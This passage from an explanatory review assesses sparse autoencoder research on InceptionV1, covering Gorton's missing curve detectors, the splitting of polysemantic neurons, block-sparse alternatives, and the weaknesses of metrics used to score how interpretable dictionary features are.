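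| Layer | Part used | Neurons | Expansion factor | Dictionary features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv2d0 | whole layer | 64 | 2 | 128 |
| conv2d1 | whole layer | 64 | 4 | 256 |
| conv2d2 | whole layer | 192 | 4 | 768 |
| mixed3a | 3×3 branch | 128 | 8 | 1,024 |
| mixed3b | 5×5 branch | 96 | 8 | 768 |

She sampled activation vectors from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph and trained the autoencoders on 5 billion vectors, counting repeats. She favored positions with large activations because most positions show background and barely activate the network. To interpret a feature, she looked at its visualization and at photographs drawn at random from ten equal intervals between zero and its maximum activation. She also found that the copy of InceptionV1 in Lucent, a visualization library, had a modified normalization step that altered the network's behavior, and she corrected it before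 comparing her results with the older ones.

In mixed3a and mixed3b, Gorton used only one branch because she expected each feature to stay in the branch with the most suitable window size. That assumption is reasonable for curves, since all 30 curve-related neurons in mixed3b are in the 5×5 branch, but it may not hold for other features. Bozoukov, who later trained autoencoders on whole layers, found that neurons in the 5×5 branch of mixed4d accounted for only about 40% to 60% of the features for animal parts, so an autoencoder that used only this branch would miss the rest.

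### Features that no single neuron shows

Gorton's first claim is that the dictionaries contain interpretable features that aren't visible in any single neuron. She gives one example from each layer. In conv2d1, feature 196 responds to a gradual change in brightness. The neuron that contributes most to it is conv2d1:44, which the 2020 overview could not categorize. The dictionary divides this neuron's activity among interpretable features for brightness gradients at several angles, color contrasts and complex edge patterns.

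In mixed3b, neuron 376 responds to boundaries, and more strongly when there is fur on one side. The dictionary has a general boundary feature and a separate feature for fur boundaries at the same angle. This is a less serious problem for the original approach, because "a boundary, preferably with fur" is already a fair description of the neuron. A large dictionary may also have a separate feature for a special case that a smaller one would include in the general feature.

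Gorton called the paper a very early report. She thought her examples represented a general trend but did not try to defend this systematically. Five examples from dictionaries with a total of 2,944 features can't show how many are interpretable. People would have to judge random samples of features and neurons, without knowing which were which, to find that out.

### The gaps in the curve family

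Cammarata and his colleagues had noticed in 2020 that their ten curve detectors didn't cover all angles equally well. They plotted the neurons' responses around a circle by curve angle, with stronger responses farther from the center. The plot had two large gaps at the top and smaller ones at the bottom. They explained the gaps partly by pointing to double-curve detectors, neurons that respond to curves at two different angles. The layer therefore needed neurons that weren't pure curve detectors to help represent the missing angles.

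*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* repeated the test with dictionary features. Some features responded to drawn curves much as the known neurons did. Others responded most strongly to angles in the gaps between the known neurons' angles, and together they filled several of those gaps. The paper plots only some of the new curve detectors and gives no total.

The layer already represented these curves, although no single neuron had been listed as a detector for them. The autoencoder's only input is the activations of the 96 neurons in the branch, so it can't respond to a curve that none of them responds to. A feature for an angle in a gap has to combine neurons that each respond somewhat to that angle, probably including double-curve detectors.

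The number of missing detectors also isn't fixed, because the angle of a curve varies continuously. Twelve evenly spaced features would each cover 30 degrees, and 36 would each cover 10. A larger dictionary might therefore contain more curve detectors for the same network.

### Splitting a double-curve neuron

Gorton's third claim is that the dictionaries can split polysemantic neurons into purer features. Her main example is 3b:359, a double-curve detector that the 2020 overview described as probably polysemantic. Of the three features that contribute most to this neuron, two respond to one curve each and the third responds to both.

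Gorton suspected that the third feature was a mistake by the autoencoder, so she trained two more autoencoders with a larger penalty *λ*. As *λ* increased, the maximum activation of the double-curve feature fell and that of both single-curve features rose.

This fits her suspicion, but the penalty would favor the same result even if the network treated the double curve as one thing. In the three-neuron example, separate features for the two curves reduced the total activation from 7 to 5, and a larger *λ* gives this reduction more influence. The experiment therefore shows that separate curves give a sparser description of the layer. The weights from each single-curve feature to the next layer could show whether the network also uses the curves separately. If a later circle detector used them at different places on its rim, that would be good evidence that it does. The paper doesn't include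 such a test.

### Do the ten curve neurons survive?

Gorton's evidence mostly backs the original curve detectors, since the dictionary contains features that closely match them. This match supports the view that those neurons are meaningful, because the autoencoder's loss doesn't favor directions that lie along a neuron's axis. If we rotated all the activation vectors and the dictionary together, the loss would stay the same. The match would be more convincing with a measure of how closely each feature's direction lies along its neuron's axis, because responses to drawn curves cover only part of what a feature does.

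Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, including Cammarata, propose a different description in *Structuring Sparsity* (2026). Their method groups the directions in a dictionary into blocks and limits how many blocks can be active at once, but allows any combination of directions within an active block. A block can therefore represent something that varies continuously, such as the angle of a curve.

When Fel and colleagues applied this method to InceptionV1, they found that a single block responded to curves at every angle. As a drawn curve turned through a full circle, the block's activity traced a closed loop. They broke this loop down into waves and found that the wave repeating once per turn accounted for 59% of the variation, the one repeating twice for 18%, and the one repeating three times for 12%. The twice-per-turn wave is the same for a curve and for that curve turned by 180 degrees, which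 they think explains why some of the neuron families described in 2020 repeat after half a turn.

Fel and colleagues conclude that the neurons and Gorton's features are both fragments of one continuous structure, and that the large number of curve features comes from the autoencoder rather than the network. The loop and the ten neurons can still both be correct descriptions of the same activity, because ten narrow detectors spaced around a circle would also trace a loop made up of several waves. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that enough waves can describe any pattern, so they compare their result with a random baseline. In 2024, Gorton had also mentioned evidence that the curve features lie on a continuous structure.

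One argument for blocks is that they take fewer bits to identify which directions are active. Identifying two active blocks out of 100 takes about 12 bits. If each block has three directions, identifying the same six directions out of 300 separate ones takes about 40. Fel and colleagues found that blocks gave shorter descriptions overall for DINOv3, a recent vision model, even after counting the bits needed to describe the remaining error. They also tested the method on artificial data made by adding up circles, spheres and similar shapes. Blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variation in each shape, compared with about 53% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. The researchers built these data to suit blocks, so the test shows what blocks can do when such structures exist, not how common the structures are in real networks.

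### The later layers

The neurons that most troubled the Circuits group were in InceptionV1's later layers. Bozoukov trained autoencoders on mixed4a to mixed4e with 16 times as many features as neurons, or 8,192 for a layer of 512. His autoencoders keep the 32 largest feature activations for each vector and set the rest to zero, instead of using a sparsity penalty. He chose this design partly because ordinary sparse autoencoders can have many features that almost never activate.

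He describes a chain of features across three layers. In mixed4b, separate features respond to animals facing left and animals facing right. Both feed into a feature for animal faces in mixed4c, which feeds into features for fluffy white dogs and dog legs in mixed4d. The chain resembles the dog-head circuit from *Zoom In*, but consists of features instead of neurons. He also reports that Gorton found interpretable features within polysemantic neurons of mixed5b and traced a circuit from mixed5a to mixed5b.

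These results suggest that autoencoders can help where single neurons are hard to interpret. But Bozoukov chose his examples, and he trained only on the ten strongest activation vectors in each photograph, so the dictionaries may represent weaker activity poorly. He doesn't estimate how many polysemantic neurons his autoencoders can split.

### Are dictionary features easier to interpret?

The largest reported advantage over ordinary units comes from CLIP, a model that matches images with text. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach and colleagues (2025) scored each unit by the average similarity between pairs of images, giving more weight to pairs in which both images strongly excite the unit. The best original unit scored 0.01 in all five places they examined. The best feature from one type of autoencoder scored between 0.57 and 0.73 with a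 dictionary no larger than the original layer, and 1.00 with one 64 times as large. In a study with 71 people, the majority's choice of the more focused of two sets of images matched the score in 79% of cases.

The score is meaningful to people, but the comparison isn't a fair test of neurons like those in InceptionV1. Most of the original units were coordinates of CLIP's residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds. No ReLU acts on these coordinates, so there is little reason to expect them to be meaningful. They can also be negative, and the score rescales each unit's lowest value to 0 and its highest to 1. If a unit ranges from −10 to 10, an activation of 0 becomes 0.5. Nearly every pair of images then affects the score, so it can be close to zero even if the images that activate the unit most all show the same thing. A ReLU neuron that outputs zero for most images wouldn't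 have this problem.

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, found another weakness in the score. Its average over all features hardly changed when they replaced trained autoencoders with an untrained one or with random activations. The score was meant for single features, so averaging it isn't quite the intended use. Still, the average shouldn't be the only evidence that a whole dictionary is interpretable.

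Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, used another measure. A language model reads captions of image patches, writes a label for a feature and predicts the feature's activation on other patches. Across 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and dataset, the average correlation between predicted and real activations ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. It had no clear relationship to the score from Pach and colleagues. The low correlations may partly reflect poor captions or poor dictionaries. One of the three types of autoencoder was hardly sparse, with about half of its features active at a time.

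Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested autoencoders with either the feature directions or the activation patterns fixed at random values. These baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained autoencoders, so a good score is weak evidence that training has found the network's own features.

None of these comparisons tests InceptionV1's ReLU neurons against dictionary features with human judges. Chiaburu and colleagues describe the wider research as inconclusive, with some studies finding dictionary features easier to interpret than neurons and others finding the features fragile. Many researchers still start from the features. *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, for example, uses sparse autoencoders to avoid polysemantic neurons when it compares vision models. That is a sensible precaution, but such a study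 can't show how much worse the neurons would have done.

The curve family is still the best evidence for treating InceptionV1's neurons as units of analysis, since the autoencoder found close matches to the curve neurons researchers already knew. In the study by Colin and colleagues, neurons in other networks also did fairly well with human judges, although directions found by matrix factorization did somewhat better.

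### Features that split and change

A large enough dictionary may split one concept among several features. Klotz and colleagues give the example of a striped belly, which a dictionary might represent with one feature for stripes and another for the belly region. When they compared features with human labels for photographs of birds and everyday scenes, groups of up to three features matched the labels better than single features did. A researcher may therefore have to combine several dictionary features to get one concept, which is also a problem with neurons.

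Dictionaries can also fail in the opposite way, by merging concepts that often occur together into one feature. A general feature can fail to activate on some examples where a more specialized feature activates instead, so a "dog" feature might not activate on poodles.

Sparse autoencoders can also learn different features in different training runs. *Concept-SAE* (2025) cites a paper by Paulo and Belrose on this, *Sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features*. One harmless reason could be that the preferred angles in a curve family are partly arbitrary, so two runs could find different sets of real curve detectors. But a circuit described using one set would need rewriting for the other, a problem that doesn't arise with a trained network's neurons.

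### Testing what the features do

A feature can match a label well without responding to the thing the label describes. Klotz and colleagues tested this by editing photographs to change one attribute, for example from a plain breast to a spotted one. For each attribute added or removed, they recorded +1 if any feature matched to it became active after the edit, −1 if all its matched features became inactive, and 0 otherwise. The final score is the average for added attributes minus the average for removed ones. If the averages are 0.3 and −0.4, the score is 0.7.

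With one common type of autoencoder trained on bird photographs, larger dictionaries matched the labels better up to 2,048 features, but their scores on edited photographs peaked at a smaller size and then fell sharply. A larger dictionary can therefore match labels better on ordinary photographs while responding less reliably to the attribute itself. Not every type of autoencoder showed this decline, but all matched the labels much less well than directions fitted to the labels, so the vision model contained information that the dictionaries didn't separate into features.

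Researchers can also test a feature by changing its activation. Pach and colleagues set single features to chosen values in the image-processing part of LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. Doing so could add a concept to the model's answers or suppress one, so at least some features have the expected effect on the output. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) recommends treating features as hypotheses to test in such experiments.

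A causal effect from editing a dictionary's directions doesn't show that training found especially good ones. In tests by Korznikov and colleagues, partly random dictionaries scored 0.73 for causal editing and trained ones scored 0.72.

### What the dictionary leaves out

A dictionary rarely reproduces a layer exactly. In the experiments by Chiaburu and colleagues, the autoencoders accounted for 89% to 99% of the variation in the activations, but a high percentage didn't guarantee interpretable features.

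How much an autoencoder's errors matter depends on the task. Fel and colleagues gradually reduced the precision of DINOv3's activations to test how much error the model could tolerate. Losing 20% of the variation barely affected classification, but depth estimation needed about 90% of the variation to keep 95% of its accuracy. An autoencoder's errors may do more damage than this rounding, because they could remove a rare feature entirely.

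*The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* doesn't report how much of each layer its dictionaries leave unexplained. This matters most for the claim that the curve neurons are pure. If 3b:379 had a weak second response to fur, for example, the autoencoder might leave that response in the reconstruction error and produce a curve feature that looks purer than the neuron.
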